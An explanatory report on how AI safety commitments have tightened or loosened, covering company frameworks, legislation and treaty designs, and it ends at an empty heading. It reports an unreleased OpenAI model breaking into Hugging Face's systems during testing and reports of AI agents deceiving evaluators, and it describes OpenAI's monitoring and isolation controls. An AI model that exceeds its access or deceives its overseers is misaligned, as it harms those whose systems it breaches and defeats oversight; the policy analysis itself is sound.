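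The November talks ended without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations were now arguing that MARPOL's air-pollution annex could not require payments. The IMO's lawyers had advised that it could if the parties agreed. At the start of the December meeting, governments turned the day reserved for an adoption vote into another day of negotiation.

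They finished on 4 December with an outline for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. The two levels of fuel limits would start as a single level and split later, with the date and targets still undecided. Companies could also comply by investing in clean-shipping projects, which might earn them a return. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states would be the last to benefit, because companies would choose the most profitable projects.

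The outline did not replace the original plan, which is still formally available. Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports that governments would need to approve an alternative in April 2027 and adopt it in October. It could then take effect in February 2029, after the usual sixteen months. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* also estimates that carbon pricing will start in 2029 at the earliest. Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes to the next session.

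Industry opposition can't fully explain the failure. Before the December talks, 107 shipping organisations called for a workable global framework (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*). Many shipowners wanted predictable rules and feared a patchwork of regional ones. But they did not necessarily all support this plan, and the payments remained contentious.

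The normal MARPOL procedure was still working for other rules. Stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic had been bundled with the carbon-price plan in October 2025 and were delayed along with it. After governments separated the two, the parties adopted the less controversial pollution limits at the spring 2026 meeting, to take effect sixteen months later, on 1 September 2027. This suggests that the carbon price failed because of its cost and the dispute over a global fund, and that the procedural argument gave opponents a way to stop it.

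### Reviews, scheduled cuts and tacit acceptance

A scheduled review is most useful when something relevant, such as the price of a technology, has changed since the last decision. The review can then prompt governments to make changes they are already willing to accept. It has little influence on a government that expects to lose from a stricter limit, and the Kyoto case suggests that making voluntary tightening easier doesn't help much. A stronger long-term goal is not good evidence that a review worked, because the 2023 shipping strategy set one without securing the rules to meet it.

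Scheduled cuts are more reliable once they are in force, because governments have to act to stop them. They also give companies dates to plan around. But it is hard to get governments to accept the full schedule at the start, as the carbon-price plan shows. A schedule can also turn out too lenient if technology improves quickly, so it works better with a review that can bring later cuts forward. If the review talks fail, the existing cuts should stay in place.

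Tacit acceptance lets a rule that governments have already adopted take effect without waiting for slow ratification, which delayed the Doha Amendment. It doesn't create the majority needed to adopt the rule. It can save years when a technical standard has broad support, but it may lead opponents of a costly new obligation to fight harder before the vote, since they will have fewer chances to stop it afterwards.

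## Have AI safety commitments tightened or loosened so far?

AI companies have loosened their written promises not to build or release dangerous models, but they have also promised to report risks and let outsiders check their work. In the second half of 2026, after models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards and held models back. Legislators have added legal duties, although the European Union has postponed some of its own.

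Most company commitments require stricter safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, a kind of trigger that neither treaty has. The stricter rule is set in advance, as with a scheduled cut, but it depends on a test result instead of a date, and the company usually runs the test itself.

| Instrument | Tightening device | Who may tighten | Who may loosen | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
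| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk thresholds that each company sets | Each company | Each company | More signatories |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability triggers; risk reports every 3–6 months | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board | Looser duty to pause; more reporting and outside review |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability triggers | OpenAI | OpenAI | Looser release rule in 2025; stricter monitoring and isolation in 2026 |
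| White House accord, 2026 | Regular meetings on standards | The signatories | Any signatory, since nobody can enforce it | New promise of outside audits |
| EU AI Act | Scheduled reviews; a computing threshold the Commission can change | The Commission for the threshold, EU legislators for most duties | The same bodies | Later start for high-risk duties; new bans |
| California's SB 53 | Yearly review of definitions | State legislature | State legislature | First review due by January 2027 |
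| New York's RAISE Act | Fixed start date | State legislature | State legislature | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from a fixed date | State legislature | State legislature | Audits start in 2028 |

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their strongest promise was that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, according to the UK government, which organised the pledge with South Korea. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework agreed to do so before the next summit, in France.

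The web page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists only one later change, the addition of more signatories in February 2025. This extends the commitments to more companies but doesn't make them stricter. Each company also decides which risks are intolerable, so it can loosen its own framework without any change to the shared text.

Four major developers agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to open their models for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

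The US government made a similar request in June 2026, in an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the government is asking for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. This is more than companies had to provide before, but only a third of the time officials first proposed.

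### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

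The trigger has worked at least once. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third safety level, which includes automated filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better filters. That is the company's own account, but events did follow the policy's design, since Anthropic wrote the requirement first and applied it when its models became more capable.

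Anthropic was also revising the requirements. The table lists the main changes in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sorted by how they changed what the company had to do.

| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research | Full assessments every six months instead of three; fewer fixed rules for testing |
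| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; outside review in some cases | No general pledge to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | – |
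| 3.4, July 2026 | Public notice of every redaction in a risk report | Complete reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Anthropic lengthened the assessment interval to six months after finishing one round of tests three days late, and said the change would avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). The longer interval may be worthwhile if it leads to better tests, but it reduces the minimum number of assessments over two years from eight to four. A large increase in computing power would trigger an assessment sooner.

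Anthropic also had a technical reason for excluding insiders from the security standard. It argued that the main danger from weapons advice is many users getting past a model's safeguards, which is more likely than an employee stealing the model. Even if that is correct, Anthropic narrowed the standard the same month it first had to meet it.

### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. The old policy required Anthropic to keep the risks from its models acceptably low whatever other companies did. In the new one, most of the safeguards needed to do that are recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

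Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that its tests could no longer show whether some models had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it was hard to argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

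Anthropic also argued that governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first, and that one company might be unable to reach the highest safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported by Firstpost.

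Critics replied that a commitment is worth little if a company drops it when it becomes burdensome. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are reliable.

An Anthropic employee defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the employee concedes that readers could easily have seen the old policy as a way for the company to bind itself.

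The earlier warning is a reasonable defense against the charge of breach, but the revision still loosened the commitment, because a pause that Anthropic had required of itself became optional in most circumstances. The warning also means that the original pledge was weaker than it looked, since the company could revise it just when pausing would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

### When would Anthropic still have to delay?

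Anthropic's current policy keeps three commitments that depend on competitors. They mainly apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
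| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither of these commitments to delay would apply if Anthropic and a company with weak safeguards were both a few months from a highly capable model. Anthropic would not have a clear lead, and its competitors would not all have strong safety measures. The policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

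The definition of a highly capable model matters for the same reason. The threshold is crossed if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. If progress had been equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling its speed would mean fitting two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

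In July 2026, Anthropic clarified this test in a way that makes it harder to meet. Suppose other causes would have slowed progress to threefold a year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the speed (3 × 3 = 9), but the overall trend would be unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because there would be no clear reason to expect further acceleration. Neither the promises to delay nor the requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted risk report would then apply.

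Parts of the policy discourage backsliding. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken them simply because it failed to meet them. The board can change all of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose board members, and no outsider can veto a change.

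Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of its roadmap goals in October 2026, ahead of its own January 2027 deadline. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success, so the goal was probably not trivial, but the company both set the target and judged the result. Its next deadlines include 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

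### Did OpenAI loosen its release rule?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by the severity of the harm they could enable. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. It had previously promised not to release anything above "medium" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also moved the risk of political manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service.

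OpenAI's release rule changed less than the risk labels suggest. The 2023 framework rated a model for release after taking its safeguards into account, so a model with dangerous abilities could still be "medium" if the safeguards worked. The 2025 version rates the abilities themselves and then asks whether the safeguards are sufficient. The same model could therefore be "medium" under the 2023 framework and "high" under the 2025 one, and OpenAI might release it under both. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the revision as a stronger requirement for what counts as sufficient protection.

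OpenAI's clause about competitors is a clearer case of loosening. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not increase the overall level of risk. Fortune reports that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards favours tightening, but it is also weak.

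OpenAI first used its highest rating, Critical, in September 2026 for a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating brought stronger safeguards but did not prohibit release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, another model rated Critical, and planned to expand access over the following weeks.

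### Safeguards after the incidents of 2026

Company practice tightened most after a failure. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) introduced stronger isolation requirements for programs that run model-written code. A single breach should not be enough to give the model unauthorised internet access. OpenAI also made monitoring mandatory for all evaluations and trial-and-error training in which its more capable models use tools. Previously it had monitored only the activities it considered riskiest.

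The monitoring starts with automatic detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful AI systems, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it recorded. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert OpenAI's staff. The staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

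OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. It also paused one type of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The extra computing and the delays make it harder to dismiss these measures as a change in wording.

By November, OpenAI was training its most capable models without live internet access. It also required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

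These practices are stricter than before, but OpenAI can also relax them. It said in August that it would bring them together in a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that this rewrite was already under way. If the new version lists a pause or an internet ban only as a current practice, OpenAI could drop it more easily than if the framework required it.

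Anthropic also took stricter steps than its written policy required. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and moved technical staff to safety and security work. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

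Amodei said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular security or safety risk. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, so the delays will be an early test of whether investors accept the cost. The announcement also complicates the criticism of the February rewrite, since Anthropic paused releases nine months after dropping its general promise to pause. The rewrite's defenders were right that the company could still choose to pause, but it is equally free to resume.

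In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls these measures first steps that he hopes to formalise over time. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. It would also limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors and set a pace for AI development more broadly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the standards Anthropic wants others to match are still badly inadequate.

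OpenAI has also proposed shared limits. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a plan in which developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. They would first have to show that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. A further limit would cap how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would review this cap regularly and could raise it as safety improved. Unlike the Montreal limits, it would start strict and loosen as evidence justified it.

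### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including whether a model hacks other systems, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. They also promised to use an independent external auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the results.

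Promising an outside audit is stricter than having no audit, but companies keep much of the control over it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report successful audits after very different checks. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators inside the company, as Amodei had promised before the accord.

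The accord is also not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories will meet regularly to set standards and could tighten the accord then, but they have no deadline for doing so. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

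### How can the EU AI Act change?

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most capable general-purpose models face extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The European Commission can raise or lower that number without a new law.

A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. The procedure resembles tacit acceptance, except that either institution can block the change alone.

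Lowering the threshold would tighten the law by covering more models. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ calculations, for example, is below the current threshold but would be above one of 5 × 10²⁴. Raising the threshold would loosen the law. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations would no longer be covered automatically. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not as capable as the others.

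The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold so far. Even a fixed threshold can cover more models over time, because developers tend to use more computing power for each new generation. More efficient training has the opposite effect, since it lets developers build equally capable models below the threshold.

As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. A wider evaluation is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can add high-risk uses itself, subject to the same right of objection, but it needs new legislation to ban another practice.

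The largest change so far came through ordinary legislation. The 2026 Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI systems that screen job applicants. According to The National Law Review (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned, and for AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months.

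This loosened the law for that period, though the eventual duties remain. Legislators can therefore move a fixed date before it arrives, in this case only six days before the first deadline. The Omnibus tightened the law elsewhere by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models are separate from the high-risk rules and have applied since August 2025.

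### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 made some of what companies had done voluntarily a legal duty. Since January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and their reasons. Each violation of their own framework can lead to a fine of up to $1 million.

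The law makes it easier to see when a company weakens its framework, but does not forbid it. The fines may also encourage cautious promises, because a company that commits to less has fewer ways to break the law. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers specific regulatory obligations. California may therefore be unable to enforce the more ambitious goals in Anthropic's roadmap.

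SB 53 also requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. The state's technology department will recommend whether to change which models and developers the law covers, but the coverage changes only if the legislature acts. The review could matter a great deal if more efficient training methods let companies build dangerous models below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

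New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law makes companies' duties stricter, but the state has already weakened the penalties. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and that December the governor agreed to sign it with a maximum of $1 million.

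Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which is the closest any AI commitment in this section's table comes to a scheduled cut. Legislators could still remove or delay the audits, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.

A federal law could also override, or preempt, the state laws. Thezvi notes that Amodei opposes broad preemption. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker national standard, companies could be freed from several duties at once, including audits that have not yet begun.

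## Which treaty mechanisms could work for AI safety commitments?

AI safety commitments could borrow most of the two treaties' mechanisms, though few would work unchanged. The easiest to copy is probably the Montreal Protocol's critical-use exemption, which lapses unless the user shows that it is still necessary. Tightening commitments by vote would be too slow without an emergency power to act before a vote. Paris-style pledges would need common tests so that outsiders could compare them.

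The choice also depends on who makes the commitment. Governments need a treaty if they want a majority vote to bind states that oppose a limit. A government can use national law to impose deadlines, audits and fines on companies without waiting for other countries, but the law doesn't restrain competitors that operate only abroad. A company can adopt a safeguard within days and drop it just as quickly, unless a law or contract requires it to keep the safeguard.

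### How closely does AI resemble CFCs?

AI, like CFCs, has few suppliers. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Taiwan makes most of them. For this reason, Baxter's *The Architecture of the Threshold* proposes a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol. Because the chips are physical and hard to manufacture, inspectors could use them to enforce a ceiling on the size of training runs.

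Inspectors can count chips and calculations much as customs officers count tonnes of gas, but counting chips or calculations doesn't measure safety. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever makes it, whereas two models trained with the same number of calculations can have very different abilities and safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the most dangerous AI development. The treaty limits the number of calculations used in training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

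Testing finished models doesn't fully solve the problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that benchmarks can establish an AI system's safety as crash tests do for cars. When ozone researchers doubted their measurements, they could check one instrument against another. According to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a British team found severe thinning over Antarctica and first assumed its instruments were broken. NASA then confirmed the finding from satellite readings that its software had flagged as errors. An AI system, by contrast, can interfere with the measurement. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* mentions reports in 2026 of AI agents deceiving their human evaluators.

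CFC makers also had substitutes to sell, which Carbon Brief gives as one reason ozone policy moved faster than climate policy. AI is closer to fossil fuels in this respect. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) notes that fossil fuels are essential to much of the economy and that many large businesses earn nearly all their revenue from them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic similarly depend on selling AI.

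In AI, the closest equivalent to a substitute chemical is a model with the same abilities and better safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring requires extra computing, but a company would probably accept that more readily than a ban on its next model. Governments should therefore find it easier to tighten rules on safeguards than limits on what models can do.

Rivals may also gain much more by breaking an AI agreement than an environmental one. A country that kept making CFCs could sell more of them, but one that kept developing AI while others stopped might gain a military advantage. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* that even worried developers are afraid to slow down because a competitor could get ahead.

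Whether a government gains by cheating on a joint halt depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Suppose it values winning the race at 100, a joint halt at zero and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it puts the chance that racing causes a catastrophe at 5 per cent, cheating by racing while others halt is worth (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) = 45. At 20 per cent, it is worth −120. Governments that differ only in their estimate of the risk could therefore disagree about whether to cheat.

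Another objection is that AI has too many uses for a treaty designed around one hazard. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* raises this objection to comparisons with nuclear technology, and it also applies to comparisons with refrigerants. Limiting only the largest training runs avoids part of the problem. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of the draft treaty, explains that the treaty's thresholds exclude most household and personal use. But the largest models also have the widest range of uses, so the limit would still affect many industries.

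### Limits that the parties can tighten by vote

Voting worked in the Montreal Protocol partly because large producers came to support the cuts. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* reports that the major companies backed the phase-out after some deliberation. The United States and China lead in AI, and neither is likely to let smaller countries outvote it on a technology it considers vital to its security.

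Weighting votes by computing power, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol weighted them by consumption of ozone-depleting substances, would not satisfy both leading AI countries. Suppose one has 55 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the other has 20 per cent, and a new limit needs the support of countries with two-thirds of the total. The first country can block any proposal, but the second cannot, because the others have 80 per cent between them. The second may therefore refuse to join without a veto.

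Scher and colleagues propose a treaty run by an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would have to agree unanimously on any policy, and either country could veto a decision by the treaty's technical body. Together, the two could also amend the treaty for every other party without ratification, so smaller countries would give up far more control than they did under the Montreal Protocol.

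An earlier draft treaty is less clear about who decides. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations and regulate those above 10²¹. The parties would review the ban's threshold at least once a year, and an international agency would adjust both figures. But the draft only commits governments to negotiate the creation of that agency, and its articles on thresholds contain no voting rule, so it would be unclear who could change the limits until the agency existed.

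A treaty clause that combined a majority vote with the two vetoes could read:

> The parties may lower the computing limit by a two-thirds majority that includes the United States and China. The new limit binds every party after 30 days. The parties may raise the limit only by consensus.

The last sentence differs from the Montreal Protocol, which uses the same procedure to tighten and loosen limits. This change would protect cautious countries from a deal between the two leaders, but it could also deter countries that fear being stuck with an unnecessary limit.

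### How fast would the procedure need to be?

An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol normally takes at least a year, because it requires six months' notice before the meeting and another six months before the change becomes binding. That delay was acceptable for refrigerants, since a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage from one year to the next, but an AI limit could be out of date before it took effect.

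Suppose the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. It would double three times in a year, making it eight times as long. If the best systems could complete one-hour tasks when a government proposed a limit, they could complete eight-hour tasks by the time the limit became binding a year later. The table applies the same rate to other procedures.

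| Procedure | Delay | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | None | None |
| Objection period for changing the EU AI Act's computing threshold | 3 months, or 6 if extended | 1.7 or 2.8 times |
| Montreal adjustment, minimum notice periods | 12 months | 8 times |
| Most of the 1995 Montreal adjustments | About 14 months | 11 times |
| MARPOL amendment by tacit acceptance, after adoption | At least 16 months | 16 times |
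| Wait between review conferences in the MIRI draft | 3 years | 512 times |

The trend may not last, and a system that completes tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. But even with a doubling time of seven months, task length would more than triple in a year.

Regulators may also need to revise limits more often than a yearly procedure allows, because a fixed threshold becomes looser as training becomes more efficient. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites an argument by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler for revising thresholds as often as "every couple of months". If governments proposed a change every two months and each took a year to become binding, they would propose five more before the first one did.

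Governments could change limits faster by agreeing on a range in the treaty and letting a technical body set the limit within it, much as EU legislators let the Commission change the AI Act's threshold. Scher and colleagues go further by letting the head of their proposed technical body change a computing threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it.

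This solves the problem of delay but not of deadlock, because either superpower could end the emergency limit by withholding approval. A stricter version would reverse the default:

> The technical body may lower the computing limit by up to 90 per cent with immediate effect. The lower limit remains in force until the council agrees to replace it.

Governments would be giving up more control, so they might accept this only for a narrow set of emergencies.

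Capability tests could trigger a stricter rule without any meeting. Companies already use such triggers, but Anthropic found that its tests could no longer show whether some models had crossed a threshold. There is also a risk of gaming. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects organisations with money at stake to work towards satisfying a treaty's conditions whatever the conditions were meant to achieve. A trigger should therefore apply when the results are unclear, and the developer should not run the test alone:

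> If independent tests cannot rule out that a model can attack well-protected computer systems without human help, its developer must isolate the model within 24 hours. The developer may release the model only after the technical body approves its safeguards.

The MIRI draft links tests to limits less directly. Test results would inform later changes to the thresholds, though the technical body could also order a pause in training if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

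A fast treaty procedure is of little use if national law takes a year to catch up. The US Congress set a fixed cut-off date for methyl bromide, but an AI statute could instead refer to the treaty limit currently in force. To reduce the constitutional objection that an international body would be making American law, Congress could set the highest and lowest limits it would accept.

### A technical panel whose advice requires an answer

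The Montreal panels had more influence when they answered narrow questions, such as critical-use requests, than when they produced broad reviews of HFC alternatives, which governments did not have to act on.

Experts disagree more about AI, and many of those who understand the leading models work for the companies that sell them. Industry engineers advised the Montreal panels too, but their employers could often profit from selling substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals.

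Finke considers a council of AI safety experts that would have to approve any relaxation of a computing limit. Governments could ask it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, but they might reject its estimate. A government might worry more about mass unemployment than about losing control of AI, or be willing to accept more risk than the council. Such a government might see the council as a threat to its sovereignty and refuse to join.

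Finke describes an alternative in which the council is asked whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The answers would be easier to check. But the list might omit the problem that turns out to matter, so a developer could meet every condition and still build a dangerous system.

A panel could avoid some of these disputes by judging individual safeguards. It might ask whether a filter stops expert attackers, what it costs and how soon other developers could install it. The treaty could then require governments to respond:

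> Every three months, the panel recommends safeguards and a date for each. A recommendation becomes binding after 30 days unless a third of the parties object.

This uses the default from tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect unless parties object. A national regulator could apply the same rule to companies, and a company could let an outside panel set some of the deadlines in its own safety framework. The power to object matters most in a treaty, since governments are unlikely to give experts the final decision.

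### Scheduled cuts

In an AI treaty, the most obvious number to cut on a schedule is the computing limit.

Suppose that each year developers need only half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. After two years, a limit of 10²⁴ calculations would permit a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁴ at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the limit would have to fall to 5 × 10²³ after one year and 2.5 × 10²³ after two. If efficiency tripled each year instead, the second-year limit would permit the equivalent of 2.25 × 10²⁴, more than double the original limit. A schedule of cuts therefore needs a review that can bring them forward.

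Agreeing on a starting level would be harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for treaties or verification systems. Only four specify a limit on the calculations used in training, and the level at which they would impose a ban ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴. The strictest proposal would have prohibited it, while the loosest would allow a training run 250 times as large. The people behind these proposals favour limits, but some governments would not.

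A cut would also apply only to new models, just as CFC limits left the gas in old refrigerators. Software is harder to contain than gas because people can copy it. Governments could restrict the use of older models on large computers but might be unable to recover copies of models that developers had already published.

Scheduled safeguards are more realistic in national law. Illinois already requires audits from 2028, and its legislature could add a later step:

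> Developers must commission an outside audit every year from 2028. From 2030, they must also give the auditor continuous access to their monitoring records.

Companies would know the dates in advance, and auditors would have time to hire staff. A company that adopted the same schedule voluntarily could also cancel it.

### No-backsliding rules

The Paris Agreement's rule on progression is weak because governments can change the baseline, gases or target year between pledges. AI developers have at least as much room to change what they measure. A company could replace its filter against weapons advice with another that performs better on a new test but worse on the old one.

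Anthropic's board can revise the company's promise to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons, and California's disclosure rule doesn't forbid developers to weaken a safeguard. A stricter law could add:

> A developer must keep a safeguard in place until an independent evaluator finds that its replacement is at least as effective in the same tests.

The rule would fit well-defined safeguards such as filters and access controls. It would be harder to apply to a promise to keep catastrophic risk low, because evaluators have no agreed way to measure that risk before and after a change.

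An absolute rule could also preserve limits that later prove unnecessary. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and found none that defined a point of success at which the whole treaty would end. Most proposed limits on AI, by contrast, are meant to end eventually. Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. This avoids having to settle those conditions at the start, but companies might use the period to lobby against renewal and prepare to expand as soon as it ends.

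### Self-set pledges with regular review

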